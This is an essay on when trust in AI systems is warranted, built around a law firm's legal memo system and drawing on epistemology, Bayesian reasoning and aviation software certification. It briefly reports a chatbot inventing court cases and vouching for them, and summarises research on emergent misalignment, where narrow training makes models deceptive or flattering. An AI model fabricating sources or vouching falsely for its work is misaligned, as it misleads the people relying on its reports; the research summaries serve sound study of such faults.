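Socrates observes in Plato's *Meno* that a traveller with a true belief about the road to Larissa will get there just as well as one who knows the way. Olsson's *The Value of Knowledge* (2011) makes the same point about a gambler, who wins the same amount whether they knew which horse would win or merely believed it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge* gives Linda Zagzebski's version, in which a good cup of coffee is no better for having come from a reliable machine.

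The same argument applies to trust. Ines, from the previous section, and Lena both trust a system at 94%, Ines because she copied the figure from the vendor's brochure and Lena because of the firm's random sample. With the costs given above, both expect to lose $600 by skipping the check, which costs $1,000, so they send the memo out unchecked. If 94% is the true figure, they are both right, and a better reason for believing it would not have improved Ines's decision.

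This is correct for someone who already knows the system's accuracy. Olsson notes a similar condition in the philosophers' argument, where reliability adds nothing to a belief *already assumed true*. Ines can't assume that her belief about the system's accuracy is true, because she can't see that accuracy and the brochure would probably have given a high figure for a worse system too. Lena has a reason to think the accuracy is 94% rather than 80%. A user who is about to decide needs only the right level of trust, but can't tell which level is right without a suitable cause for that trust.

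Some philosophers have reached a similar conclusion about knowledge and justified belief. Lehrer (1990) held that knowledge needs suitable internal factors as well as external ones, and Beddor favours combining reliability with evidence. The corresponding definition of appropriate trust would require trust to have both the right level and the right cause. Requiring trust to meet both earlier definitions is still too lenient, because trust can count as warranted even if it would barely respond to a serious decline in quality.

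A stricter combined definition requires trust to stay close to accuracy at every level of quality that the user might plausibly encounter:

|T(w) − w| ≤ ε for every w in that range

Here w is the system's true accuracy on the cases at hand, T(w) is the trust the person would have at that level, and ε is the tolerated gap. Trust that passes this test works like a good thermometer, which reads 98 when the temperature is 98 degrees and would give a different reading at a different temperature. Jonah's trust fails because it is always too high, and Truetemp's fails because it would stay the same if the implant were faulty. Lena's can pass if ε allows for the few points of error in a sample of 200.

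### When conditions shift

Suppose that an update lowers the system's accuracy from 94% to 80%. Ines still trusts it at 94% and sends out memos unchecked, which saves $1,000 per memo in checking but costs an average of $2,000 in errors. Lena does the same until the firm draws another sample, when her trust falls to about 80% and she starts checking. Basing her trust on samples gave Lena no advantage while the system stayed the same, and it protects her now only because the firm sampled again.

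The philosopher David Armstrong, quoted by Olsson, says that someone with a merely true belief was right this time but is likely to be wrong when the same sort of situation arises again. If it is very unlikely to arise again, the difference between knowledge and true belief hardly matters. The cause of trust therefore matters less to a person who will consult a system once than to a firm that receives 10,000 memos a year.

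Good grounds can also prevent an overreaction. Plato compared true opinions to statues that run away unless tied down, and the Stanford Encyclopedia entry gives the example of a traveller who loses confidence because the road at first seems to lead the wrong way. If a newspaper reports that the system made an embarrassing mistake, Lena knows that her estimate already allows for about six faulty memos in every hundred, while Ines cannot tell whether the report contradicts her brochure.

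Accuracy can also shift when the system stays the same and the cases change. In Wu and Zhang's collection, 39% of the photos belonged to the criminal group. In their reply to critics, they calculated what would happen if someone used the network on the general population, taking 0.36% as China's crime rate. They assumed that it would flag 89% of criminals and 7% of everyone else:

Pr(criminal | flagged) = (0.89 × 0.0036) ÷ (0.89 × 0.0036 + 0.07 × 0.9964) ≈ 4.4%

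Under the same assumptions, about 89% of the men the network flagged in the original collection would belong to the criminal group. So even if the network could recognise criminals, someone who rightly trusted its positive results at 89% in the laboratory, and kept trusting them on the street, would be wrong about 96 of every 100 men it flagged there. Inspecting the network again would not reveal the problem, because the network has not changed. The user also has to notice that it is now being used on a different population.

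## Does warrant still depend on checked outputs?

Lena noticed the decline in the memos only because the firm's lawyers redid another sample. A partner who relies on a training record, an audit or an understanding of the system's mechanism doesn't redo any memos, but may still depend on checks that other people made.

### The relocation argument

The relocation argument has three premises and a conclusion:

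1. Warranted trust responds to a system's trustworthiness through some indicator.
2. An indicator is useful only if it goes with correct outputs.
3. For AI systems, people can learn that an indicator goes with correct outputs only by comparing it with outputs that somebody has already judged.
4. So warranted trust rests on checked outputs somewhere.

Suppose that half of the legal research systems on the market are good and half are bad. A board certifies 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. The chance that a certified system is good is then

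Pr(good | certified) = (0.9 × 0.5) ÷ (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 75%

The certificate is valuable because the board certifies 90% of good systems but only 30% of bad ones. If it certified 90% of both, the chance that a certified system is good would stay at 50%, and the certificate would be worthless. Measuring the two rates requires a group of systems already sorted into good and bad by some means other than the certificate. For legal research, this means that lawyers have redone some memos. A firm that buys a certified system depends on those lawyers' work, even though it redoes no memos itself.

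### Having warrant without being able to show it

In *Concepts of Epistemic Justification* (1985), the philosopher William Alston distinguishes *being justified*, which is a state, from *justifying*, which is an activity. This distinction poses a problem for the argument. Someone who sees milk on the table is justified in believing that it is there, even if they have done nothing to show it. In *Epistemic Circularity* (1986), Alston adds that people may not be able to say what their reasons are. A person can tell from a colleague's look and manner that the colleague is angry without knowing which details revealed it. An experienced partner might distrust a memo in the same way.

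The partner's trust still responds to something in the memo, so the first premise holds. The argument has a gap at the third premise, which is about what people can *learn* about an indicator. The causal definition of warrant requires only that trust depend on trustworthiness, whether or not anyone knows it does.

For example, Mona trusts legal AI systems trained on complete judgments, and Nils trusts those trained on summaries. Nobody has compared the two kinds of system. If training on complete judgments produces better memos, Mona's trust already follows quality to the extent that quality depends on training, so she has some warrant before anyone has checked a memo, and Nils has none. But neither they nor a firm that asks both for advice can tell which of them has warrant.

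Even if trust can be warranted without checked outputs, showing that it is warranted may require them. Mona will get good memos whether or not anyone can show that her trust is warranted, but a firm that has to choose between her advice and Nils's needs warrant that someone can show.

### Contracts that need no answer key

The second premise is about correct outputs, but people also trust AI systems to do other things. *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* (Ferrario and Loi, 2022) lists transparency and non-discrimination alongside accuracy as possible contracts. A law firm, for example, may trust its system to delete clients' files after finishing a memo. An engineer can test this by checking what the system has stored, without needing an opinion about the law.

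The firm may also trust the system to treat its clients alike. To test this, its lawyers could submit 500 pairs of questions that differ only in the client's name and compare the answers. They would also have to submit some questions twice unchanged, to see how much the answers vary anyway. If changing the name alters the conclusion more often than repetition does, the name is affecting the advice. The lawyers can discover this without knowing which answer is right. But if the contract were that the system errs equally often for large and small clients, they would need the right answers to count its errors.

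Replacing "correct outputs" with "a kept contract" easily repairs the premise. It then follows that warrant rests on observations of how systems behave, and only some of these require ground truth. This is a real concession, because people can then sometimes show that trust is warranted even where nobody knows the right answers. But it doesn't help with the firm's main contract, which is that each memo states the law correctly.

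### Links that come from theory

One objection to the third premise is that people can sometimes work out how a device will behave without checking its outputs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* lists this kind of reasoning among physicists' grounds for believing an experimental result. Physicists trust electron microscopes and radio telescopes partly because well-supported theories explain how these instruments work.

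But earlier observations support those theories, so warrant based on them still depends on checked results from other devices. The third premise is false, however, for programs that have been mathematically proved correct. If someone proves that a program always sorts a list into the right order, nobody has to check its outputs. But a proof helps only if someone can state the contract in formal terms, and nobody has a formal definition of a memo that leaves out nothing important.

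Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that the usual grounds for relying on instruments and experts do not justify relying on deep learning, the method of training large neural networks on data. Duede accepts that scientists can be justified in relying on these models, and asks what justifies them.

Some instruments work through a physical process. In a Geiger counter, radiation passing through a gas sets off a cascade of electrons that the device can measure. People can depend on such a process without understanding it. Galileo kept improving his telescopes although nobody could yet explain how their lenses magnified, and alchemists used litmus centuries before chemists had the concept of pH. Once users had learned the conditions under which these tools worked, the physical process made the results reliable. A neural network has no such direct causal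 connection to the things it describes, because its output is only a mathematical function of its input.

Other instruments, such as computer simulations, carry out a procedure based on theory. Scientists may be unable to check every step of a simulation, but they know the principles behind it and the conditions in which those principles apply. They also know what calculation a neural network performs, but not which general rules, if any, the trained network follows, or where those rules fail. Duede argues that methods for explaining single outputs don't supply this knowledge, since they only estimate how the output would change if the input were slightly different.

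A physicist who can't follow a proof may still believe the theorem because a respected mathematician proved it and others reviewed the work. This is reasonable only because somebody can examine the proof itself. Duede quotes the philosopher John Hardwig, who wrote that the "chain of appeals to authority must end somewhere", namely with a person who has the evidence. Duede says that even if a neural network has reasons for its outputs, nobody can examine them.

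This last point applies better to a network that only labels images than to one that writes legal memos. A memo sets out an argument, which a lawyer can judge without knowing how the network produced it. But judging the argument is a way of checking the output, so the example doesn't support the view that trust can be warranted without checks.

Duede's case therefore strengthens the third premise for legal AI. People have to learn from the system's results which indicators to believe when they have no theory of how it works and no hidden reasons they can inspect. Duede doesn't think this must always be so, and describes experimental methods for studying the inside of models as a new, still immature but promising kind of justification.

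### Checks that may not carry over

The step to the conclusion is open to a different objection. Even if outputs were checked, the checks may have been on another task or an earlier system, and the results may be weak evidence about the system in use. Duede applies this objection even to a model's own test scores. Developers usually test a model on cases from the same source as its training data, and several models with equally good scores can behave very differently in practice, a problem researchers call *underspecification*.

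Rare cases make it worse, because in many fields unusual events are individually rare but common as a group. Suppose a law firm's clients raise 1,000 kinds of unusual question, each making up 0.01% of the total, so that together they account for 10% of the firm's memos. A random sample of 200 memos will contain about 20 unusual questions, leaving at least 980 or so of the 1,000 kinds untested. The sample still gives a fair estimate of how often the system fails on this year's questions overall. But if a change in the law makes one of the untested kinds common next year, the estimate may be badly wrong.

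This is all compatible with the relocation argument, on which checked outputs are necessary for warrant but need not be sufficient. More checking can also give part of the reason to expect new cases to resemble old ones. Suppose the developer has updated the system ten times, and each time the score on a public test has come within three points of the accuracy in the firm's own sample. The firm then has some evidence that the public score will be a good guide to the eleventh update, though it must still assume that this update is like the first ten.

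### The experimenter's regress

If indicators depend on checked outputs, somebody has to establish that the people or instruments doing the checking are reliable too. In 1985 the sociologist Harry Collins described a similar problem in physics, which he called the *experimenter's regress*. Scientists regard a result as correct if it came from a working apparatus, and regard an apparatus as working if it gives correct results. When nobody knows what the correct result is, neither judgement can support the other.

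The main example was Joseph Weber's claim to have detected gravitational waves, the faint ripples in space predicted by Einstein's theory. Six other experiments found none. If waves of that strength existed, the other six detectors were faulty, and if they didn't, Weber's was. Collins argued that evidence alone could not settle this, and that physicists ended the dispute by negotiation, in which careers and other interests played a part.

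*Epistemology of Experimental Physics* (Boyd 2021) examines an older dispute that historians have interpreted in the same way. In the 1660s Robert Boyle and Christiaan Huygens both experimented with air pumps. When a pump removed the air around a tube of water, the water in the tube normally fell. Huygens found that it stayed up if he had first purged it of dissolved air, and he came to treat this as a sign of a good pump. Boyle suspected that Huygens's pump leaked. In 1663 Huygens travelled to London, and within about a week Robert Hooke had produced the effect there. Boyle saw it and still objected that, without a gauge, nobody knew how much air was left in the pump, and that there might be enough to hold up three or four feet of water.

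In 2015 Michael Nauenberg reported repeating the experiments with a modern pump. Ordinary water fell early because bubbles of gas collected in the tube and pushed it down. Water purged of gas stayed up until the pressure was much lower. Nauenberg estimated that seventeenth-century pumps left more than 0.15 atmospheres of pressure, enough to support about five feet of water. So Huygens had found a real effect, and Boyle was right to suspect the remaining air.

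The gauge that Boyle wanted illustrates the standard reply to Collins, made by the physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin. Scientists can test an instrument on a signal other than the one in dispute. Before using a new spectrometer on an unknown substance, for example, they can run a known-answer test by checking whether it reproduces the Balmer series, a well-known pattern in the light from hydrogen. Boyd agrees that such calibration need not be circular. It relies on earlier procedures, which rely on assumptions that later results can overturn.

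Collins doubts that a substitute signal can settle whether a detector works. Physicists tested detectors like Weber's with electrostatic pulses, but a determined critic could deny that a pulse affects the detector as a gravitational wave would. Franklin is right that calibration can break the circle, though it requires a judgement about similarity, as Collins says. Evidence can inform that judgement. A law firm could test its system on questions that courts decided after the developer finished training it. The courts' answers would not depend on the system, but disputes that reach a verdict may be harder than a partner's routine questions. The firm could check this by comparing the system's score on decided cases with its score on routine memos that lawyers have redone.

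In *Golem.AI*, Blunt (2025) finds the same regress in systems that help decide whom to hire, lend to or imprison. A company that tests a hiring system against past decisions assumes that those decisions were right. If the company wants the system to decide better than people did, it can't use their decisions as the standard, and it may have no other. Blunt concludes that society has to settle such standards through public scrutiny and democratic oversight. This is convincing for criminal sentences, where people disagree about what a good sentence is, but less so for loans, because a lender eventually learns whether the borrowers it approved repaid.

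### A gauge that certifies itself

Calibration fails if the known answers come from the instrument under test. The philosopher Jonathan Vogel illustrated this in 2000 with a driver named Roxanne, whose story Titelbaum retells. Roxanne has never checked whether her petrol gauge works. One day it reads "full", so she believes the tank is full and notes that the reading matches the contents. She does this day after day and concludes from the perfect record that the gauge is reliable.

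The gauge does in fact work. On a simple form of reliabilism, each of her beliefs about the tank is therefore justified, and her conclusion seems to follow from them. Yet she has learned nothing about the gauge, because a broken one would have given her the same record. After ten days,

Pr(10 matches | gauge works) = Pr(10 matches | gauge is broken) = 1

Stewart Cohen made a similar complaint in 2002. He argued that any theory that lets people gain knowledge from a source before they know it is reliable makes it far too easy to learn that the source is reliable. *Method Coherence and Epistemic Circularity* defends reliabilism by also requiring that a person's methods cohere with one another.

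Alston had already considered a similar argument about the senses. Suppose someone lists many things they have seen, checks each belief, and finds that 97% were true. They can check only by looking again, or by taking a photograph that somebody then has to look at. Alston calls the problem with this argument *epistemic circularity*. Its premises don't include the conclusion that the senses are reliable, but nobody could accept them without relying on that conclusion in practice.

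Alston holds that such an argument can still justify its conclusion. People may be justified in believing what they see without first having shown that their eyes are reliable, and if so, they can reason from those beliefs. But the argument can't persuade anyone who really doubts their senses. People can also defend any one belief with a further argument, but they can't defend every premise this way, because they will eventually need the original conclusion as a premise. Alston compares this to tying down a belief with a rope, then tying down that rope with another, and so on.

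Other philosophers think this view is too generous. *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?* (2016) argues that it has greater drawbacks than Alston realised. *A "Veritable Jekyll and Hyde"* mentions the critics' comparison with a detective who checks whether a murder suspect is sincere by asking the suspect. It concludes that circular arguments can't justify anything, but that no belief can be justified without some circularity at a higher level.

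Whoever is right about the senses, Roxanne can't use the same defense. People can observe the physical world only through their senses, but she could check her fuel gauge by filling the tank at a pump or driving until the car stops. AI users can usually make independent checks too. If the law firm asked its system to review the 200 sampled memos and it approved them all, the firm would learn very little. A system that has no information about a controlling decision will leave it out when writing a memo and won't flag its absence when reviewing one. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the chatbot produced assurances that the cases it had invented were real. A system's assessments of its own work can become useful evidence, but only after someone has compared them with independent ones.

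Checking therefore has to stop at abilities that people use without first proving them reliable, such as sight, memory and reasoning. For legal memos, it stops in practice with competent lawyers reading the cases. Other human knowledge starts from similar abilities, so this weakness isn't specific to trust in AI. Stopping with the lawyers becomes a problem when they can't judge the answer either.

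### Judging experts by what can be checked later

Many people who depend on experts can't judge the experts' work at all. In 2001 Alvin Goldman, the founder of process reliabilism, asked how a novice could choose between two experts who disagree. The novice might consider how well each expert argues, whether other experts agree, what qualifications and biases each has, and how often each has been right. Track records seem useless, because a novice who can't evaluate an expert's current claims presumably couldn't evaluate the old ones either.

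Goldman answered that a claim can become easier to check. Predicting an eclipse at a certain place on a certain date takes specialised knowledge, but on that date anybody there can look up and see whether it happens. A novice can learn this way that an astronomer knows things the novice doesn't. The astronomer can then help identify other experts. A few checks that need no expertise can thus support trust in many claims the novice will never be able to check.

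A partner can use this method on memos about an unfamiliar branch of law. Suppose 40 memos each contain a prediction about whether a court will uphold a clause, and 36 of the predictions turn out to be correct. Anyone can count these successes, but if courts uphold 90% of such clauses, someone who knew no law and always predicted "uphold" would also expect to get 36 right. Correct eclipse predictions are convincing because a novice could hardly make them by luck.

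A memo can also predict the winner correctly without explaining the law behind the result, for instance by leaving out the decision that determined it. And courts never test most memos, so the partner needs some reason to think that the system does as well on the untested memos as on the tested ones.

### How much the argument proves

Warranted trust in a system doesn't always require that somebody has checked its outputs, and reading the relocation argument as showing that it does goes too far. A proof can be enough for a sorting program, and a factory that makes thermometers by a well-understood process doesn't have to test each one. Neural networks are less predictable than thermometers, since two models with the same test score may behave differently in use. Anyone who relies on a new model for serious work therefore has good reason to want some of that model's own outputs checked, though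 not necessarily all of them.

A weaker conclusion is that somebody must have checked some outputs somewhere. This is true for people who want to show that their trust in the legal memos is warranted. It isn't true of every contract, because some can be proved to hold and others need no ground truth. Mona may also have warrant that nobody can yet show. But where a contract requires right answers and no proof is available, only past results can show which indicators to believe. If experts can't score any answers on a task, the evidence has to come from other tasks, with some reason to think it carries over.

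Even if somebody has to check an AI system's work somewhere, the amount of work this takes and how much it reveals depend on who does the check, when they do it and how many outputs it covers. A critic of warranted trust therefore can't conclude that moving the check gains nothing just because somebody still has to do it.

### Trust as reduced monitoring

Ferrario and Loi's account of trust makes this movement of checks easier to see. They build on a philosophical view that to trust someone is to rely on them with little or no monitoring. They distinguish three forms:

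- *Simple trust*: a person relies on a system without monitoring it and without any belief about whether it is trustworthy.
- *Reflective trust*: a person believes that the system is trustworthy, whether or not they monitor it.
- *Paradigmatic trust*: a person believes that the system is trustworthy and relies on it without monitoring.

In the best case, the system's trustworthiness causes a justified belief in it, and that belief leads the person to monitor less.

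Ferrario and Loi describe a physician who accepts a diagnostic system's outputs with little monitoring after using it many times, learning its typical errors and discussing its workings with the engineers. On an ordinary working day, a naive colleague behaves the same way, but has done no checking and trusts the system because peers praised it or it was pleasant to use. Ferrario and Loi separate work done before a system enters clinical use, such as comparing it with physicians on test cases, from work done during use, such as discussing a doubtful output with colleagues. Good evidence from before clinical use can justify doing less of this work during use.

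On this account, a user who studies an explanation is monitoring the system and therefore trusting it less, although many researchers hope that explanations will increase users' trust. In one of Ferrario and Loi's examples, a dermatologist disagrees with an AI system's answer about whether a skin lesion is cancerous, but hesitates to overrule it because the system is more accurate on average than doctors of similar experience. An explanation then shows that the system relied mostly on parts of the image far from the lesion, and the dermatologist rejects its answer. The explanation has led to more monitoring and less trust in that output, but it may give patients more reason to trust the doctor and the system as a pair. Ferrario and Loi conclude that the public can trust AI only if some of its users do not trust it completely.

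An advantage of this account for the law firm is that monitoring is measurable. If lawyers redo 200 of 10,000 memos, they monitor 2% of the output. However, the amount of monitoring alone isn't enough to determine whether trust is warranted. Two firms may now spend the same number of hours on checks, even though one tested its system thoroughly last year and the other was too busy to test it.

### What the firm gains by moving the check

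The firm could make each partner check every memo, or have senior lawyers redo 200 memos chosen at random. It could also join 99 other firms in paying an outside tester to score 2,000 memos from the same system. If each check costs $1,000, as before, the arrangements compare as follows.

| | Partners check all 10,000 | Senior lawyers redo 200 | Tester scores 2,000 for 100 firms |
|---|---|---|---|
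| Cost to the firm | $10 million | $200,000 | $20,000 |
| Expertise | Whatever each partner knows | The firm's best lawyers | Specialists in each field |
| Timing | Before each piece of advice | Early or throughout the year | Before the firm buys the system |
| Independence | Weak if partners read the memo first | Strong if lawyers research the question first | Depends on who pays the tester |
| What the firm learns | Which memos are faulty | Roughly how many are faulty | Roughly how many are faulty on the tester's questions |

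The sample saves money by showing whether further checks are worthwhile. At the earlier figure of $600 in expected losses per unchecked memo, redoing 200 memos and sending out the other 9,800 unchecked costs about $6.1 million, compared with $10 million for checking everything. If accuracy in the sample had been 80%, checking every memo would have cost less. The outside test costs each firm even less than the sample and has a margin of error of about one percentage point instead of three. But its result applies to the tester's mix of questions, which may differ from the firm's.

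Moving the check can also bring in knowledge that the partner lacks. The senior lawyers may know tax law when the partner doesn't, and a tester who serves 100 firms can afford specialists whom no single firm would employ.

An early check lets the firm find problems before it has given much advice, and a tester can use old questions that courts have since settled instead of waiting years for a ruling. But the system or the questions may change afterwards. The firm can reduce this risk by redoing four memos a week instead of 200 in January. At 94% accuracy, its lawyers would find about one faulty memo every four weeks. If an update lowered accuracy to 80%, they would find about three in the same period, and would probably notice the drop within a few months.

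Checkers can be more or less independent. A partner who reads a confident memo first may be inclined to agree with it, while the senior lawyers form their own opinion before reading it. They lose this advantage if they research with the same AI system, because they may then overlook the same decisions. An outside tester has no stake in the firm's advice but may have a reason to be lenient if the vendor pays for the test.

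If the firm moves the check, neither the sample nor the outside test shows which of the unchecked memos are faulty, so the partner should still have a memo checked when a lot depends on it. With a 6% chance of a fault, a $1,000 check is worth its price whenever a mistake would cost more than about $17,000.

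## Evidence from training and development

A firm choosing a new memo system may have no scored memos from it. It can still ask the developers how they made the system and whether systems made that way have worked before.

### What a training record contains

A training record lists the text that developers used to train a model, the objective (the quantity that training raises or lowers) and the behaviour they rewarded afterwards. The list of text is most useful for identifying what the model probably can't do well. If it contains no Ohio decisions and the system can't search for any, a law firm partner has good reason to distrust the system's memos on Ohio law. Finding every Ohio decision on the list would be a weaker reason to trust the memos, because the model may still apply the decisions badly.

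The training objective shows what the model was trained to do. A model trained only to predict the next word of legal documents gets as much credit for predicting a bad argument in those documents as a good one. Developers therefore usually train it further by rewarding some outputs over others. They can reward correct final answers or sound reasoning steps.

Suppose a developer rewards a system each time it correctly predicts whether a court upheld a clause. If courts uphold most clauses, the system can earn most of the reward by always answering "uphold". This wouldn't work if the reward depended on lawyers' grades for each step of its reasoning. A law firm partner who learns that lawyers graded the steps therefore has some reason to expect better memos, even if the system predicts outcomes no better than other systems. But this part of the training record reports earlier checking, so it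 is only as reliable as the lawyers' grading.

### Six models from one recipe

Even a complete record isn't enough to predict how a system will behave, because training involves chance. Developers usually present the examples in a random order set by a number called the seed. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) trained a speech-recognition model six times on the same 460 hours of recordings, starting from identical internal settings and changing only the seed.

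On new recordings similar to their training data, the six models' error rates differed by 0.04 percentage points. On a different collection they differed by 8.57 points, and the model with the lowest error rate on the first recordings had the highest on these. A developer who chose a model by its error rate on the first recordings would have released that one, and a buyer couldn't have discovered the problem from the training record. On a third collection, Black speakers, whose error rate was the highest of any group, saw that rate vary by 4.68 points from seed to seed. Training on 960 hours of more varied speech reduced the effect of the seed but didn't remove it.

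Language models also vary with the random seed. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that models trained with different seeds first became more alike and then diverged. Larger models later became more alike again, but smaller ones never did. Across seeds, the models' predictions agreed more reliably on common words than on rare ones. If the same is true of points of law, a training record is least informative about the rare ones.

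### Forecasting behaviour from the data

Researchers have recently tested how well people can predict a model's behaviour from its training. Much of this work concerns *emergent misalignment*, in which further training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as unsafe medical advice, makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects.

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, wrote more than 5,000 questions of the form "Would training this model on this dataset clearly increase this fault?", covering faults such as deception and flattery. Leading AI models shown 100 of the training examples did little better than guessing, with AUCs from 0.48 to 0.65 (guessing scores 0.5). Chen and colleagues then built a forecaster in which an AI auditor searched the whole dataset and rated how strongly it encouraged misbehaviour. A simple formula combined these ratings with the model's behaviour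 before training and how often each fault had appeared in earlier runs. This forecaster reached an AUC of 0.80 on stronger models and new datasets.

Chen and colleagues set the formula's weights using the scored results of weaker models. The auditor's reading of the data was informative, but they needed those results to learn how much weight to give it. They measured faults with multiple-choice questions, which may not reflect how a model behaves in open conversation. They studied only training in which a model imitates example answers.

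Forecasters may get the direction of a change right but its size wrong. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) predicted before training that one unintended behaviour would appear in 23.2% of a model's answers, and it appeared in 63.4%. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), misbehaviour is most common on questions that the original model represents internally as similar to the bad examples. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between a question's distance from those examples and misbehaviour averaged −0.73. A tester could use this distance to decide which questions to check first.

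Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a more exact pattern. They trained five models to give unsafe or flattering answers on one subject, then measured how often the fault appeared on that subject (p₁) and on another (p₂). The two rates roughly followed

Φ⁻¹(p₂) = α + β Φ⁻¹(p₁)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, and α and β depend on the pair of subjects. Models from different developers fell near the same line. When Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the line to all the models but one and predicted the one left out, the typical prediction explained 94% of the variation in flattery and 67% of the variation in unsafe answers.

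Unsafe behaviour spread much less to other subjects when the researchers trained only the model's last few layers than when they trained only its first few. Other settings in the training record, such as the learning rate, mostly moved models along the same line. However, p₁ comes from scoring the finished model's answers, so this method extends a check from one subject to another but doesn't replace that check.

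Past training runs also help predict how a new run will go. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave AI models the settings, code and first 20% of each of 682 training runs and asked them to forecast the rest of the run's progress curve. Adding the results of related runs cut the error on one kind of curve by 39%, but no method reliably predicted which runs would fail. A model with a smooth training curve may also still behave badly once it is finished.

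### Failure rates too low to test

Aircraft engineers have relied on development records for decades because they need failure rates so low that no test can confirm them. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, explains that regulators want any failure that could destroy an aircraft to occur at most about once in a billion flight hours.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see one failure if they ran a single copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

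A long record without failures supports only modest expectations. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered an observer who starts with no opinion about a system and then sees it run for t₀ hours without failing. The chance that it will run for another t hours is

Pr(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

In *Explaining Certification*, Rushby applies this reasoning to the Airbus A320 family, which had flown about 100 million hours without a catastrophic software failure. The formula gives an even chance of another 100 million hours without such a failure, and a 1 in 11 chance for the billion hours that the fleet might still fly.

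Correcting faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem, because the faults that cause errors most often appear first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

Memo systems are easier to test than flight controllers in one respect, because they receive inputs far less often. A flight controller handles ten or more inputs a second, so even a short flight gives it a great many chances to fail. Butler and Finelli calculated that testers could confirm the same failure rate in 16 days if a system received only one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second. A memo system could also produce years of work in a short time. But testers must check whether each answer is right, as Butler and Finelli point out, and for memos this is the slow part. In *Validation of ultra-high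 dependability…* (2011), a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini noted that faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible. The main doubt is then whether the marking of the results can be trusted.

### Does a careful process mean fewer failures?

Since tests can't confirm such low rates, aviation regulators rely heavily on how developers build the software. The DO-178B guidelines, issued in 1992 and later updated as DO-178C, set objectives for planning, reviewing and testing. Level A covers software whose failure could be catastrophic. Rushby counts 66 objectives for Level A, 65 for Level B, 57 for Level C and 28 for Level D.

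All these objectives concern whether the software is correct, yet each level corresponds to a tolerable *rate* of failure. Rushby connects the two through the possibility that software is perfect, meaning that it will never cause a safety failure:

Pr(failure) ≤ Pr(imperfect) × Pr(failure | imperfect)

Careful development lowers the chance that the software is imperfect, while testing limits how often imperfect software fails. According to Rushby, nuclear regulators assume that software is imperfect and require tests showing that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands. Aviation regulators assume that imperfect software will fail, so they rely entirely on careful development.

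*The Efficacy of DO-178B* (Daniels, 2014) reviewed the safety record of certified aircraft software, which was excellent. More than 22,000 certified jets were in service, and nobody had attributed the loss of an airliner carrying passengers to a software failure. But Daniels found no public data on the defect rate of Level A software, or on whether the levels differed. One analysis of the code had found no significant difference between Levels A and B. Daniels warned that if the industry doesn't know why its process works, it could stop doing something essential.

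Rushby also doubted that the process achieves one failure in a billion hours, because several incidents suggested a rate of one in ten million or worse. If extensive testing of whole aircraft had already limited imperfect software to one failure in 1,000, the development process might be leaving about a 1 in 10,000 chance that the software is imperfect. The industry's long experience and safety culture may explain part of its record.

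That record later worsened. In 2018 and 2019 two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to a faulty sensor. The software was following dangerous requirements. Rushby had already observed that essentially all flight-software failures came from bad requirements and none from programming errors. A process that compares code with its requirements can't be expected to find such a fault. Similarly, a developer could faithfully train a memo system to satisfy a marking scheme that doesn't penalize missing decisions.

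Engineers disagree about what to conclude. Littlewood and Strigini describe some who think that probabilities make no sense for design faults and that the industry should simply adopt better practices. Others argue that, since nobody can demonstrate a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours, regulators are right to certify software without such a demonstration. In *Scientific Certification*, Rushby parodies the standards' approach as "we'll show how hard we've tried." DO-178C gives no guidance on predicting reliability from measurements of the development process because, according to a passage of the standard quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

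Littlewood and Strigini reply that choosing between two sets of practices requires judging which one leads to fewer accidents, which is already a judgement about probabilities. Their reply is persuasive, and a law firm has a further reason to accept it. The firm can't decide whether to spend $1,000 checking a memo without estimating how likely the memo is to be wrong.

### Combining a development record with a test

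A development record can be combined with a test through Bayes' rule, which updates an initial probability (a *prior*) in the light of new evidence. Suppose that a new memo system is either good, and fails once in 100,000 memos, or bad, and fails once in 100. The firm's lawyers redo 200 of its memos and find no faults. A good system has a 99.8% chance of passing this test and a bad one a 13.4% chance. If g is the prior probability that the system is good, then

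Pr(good | 200 clean memos) = 0.998g ÷ (0.998g + 0.134(1 − g))

| | Prior of 50% | Prior of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failure rate before the test | 0.50% | 0.10% |
| Chance that the system is good after the test | 88% | 98.5% |
| Expected failure rate after the test | 0.12% | 0.016% |
| Expected faults in the next 10,000 memos | 12 | 1.6 |

Both columns use the same test, so the whole difference comes from what the firm knew beforehand. A firm that started at 50% would have to redo about 219 more memos, and find them all correct, to reach the result in the right-hand column. At $1,000 a memo, the better prior saves about $219,000 in checks. Even with the better prior, a single faulty memo among the 200 would reduce the chance that the system is good from 90% to about 6%.

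The result also depends on what the firm assumes about bad systems. If they fail once in 200 memos instead of once in 100, the expected failure rate after the test, under the 90% prior, is 0.021% instead of 0.016%. The milder assumption gives the worse result because a system that fails less often is more likely to pass the test. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) makes the general point that whether a prior is cautious depends on what testers observe and what they want to claim. It considers every prior that fits the available evidence and reports the worst result.

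### Where the 90% comes from

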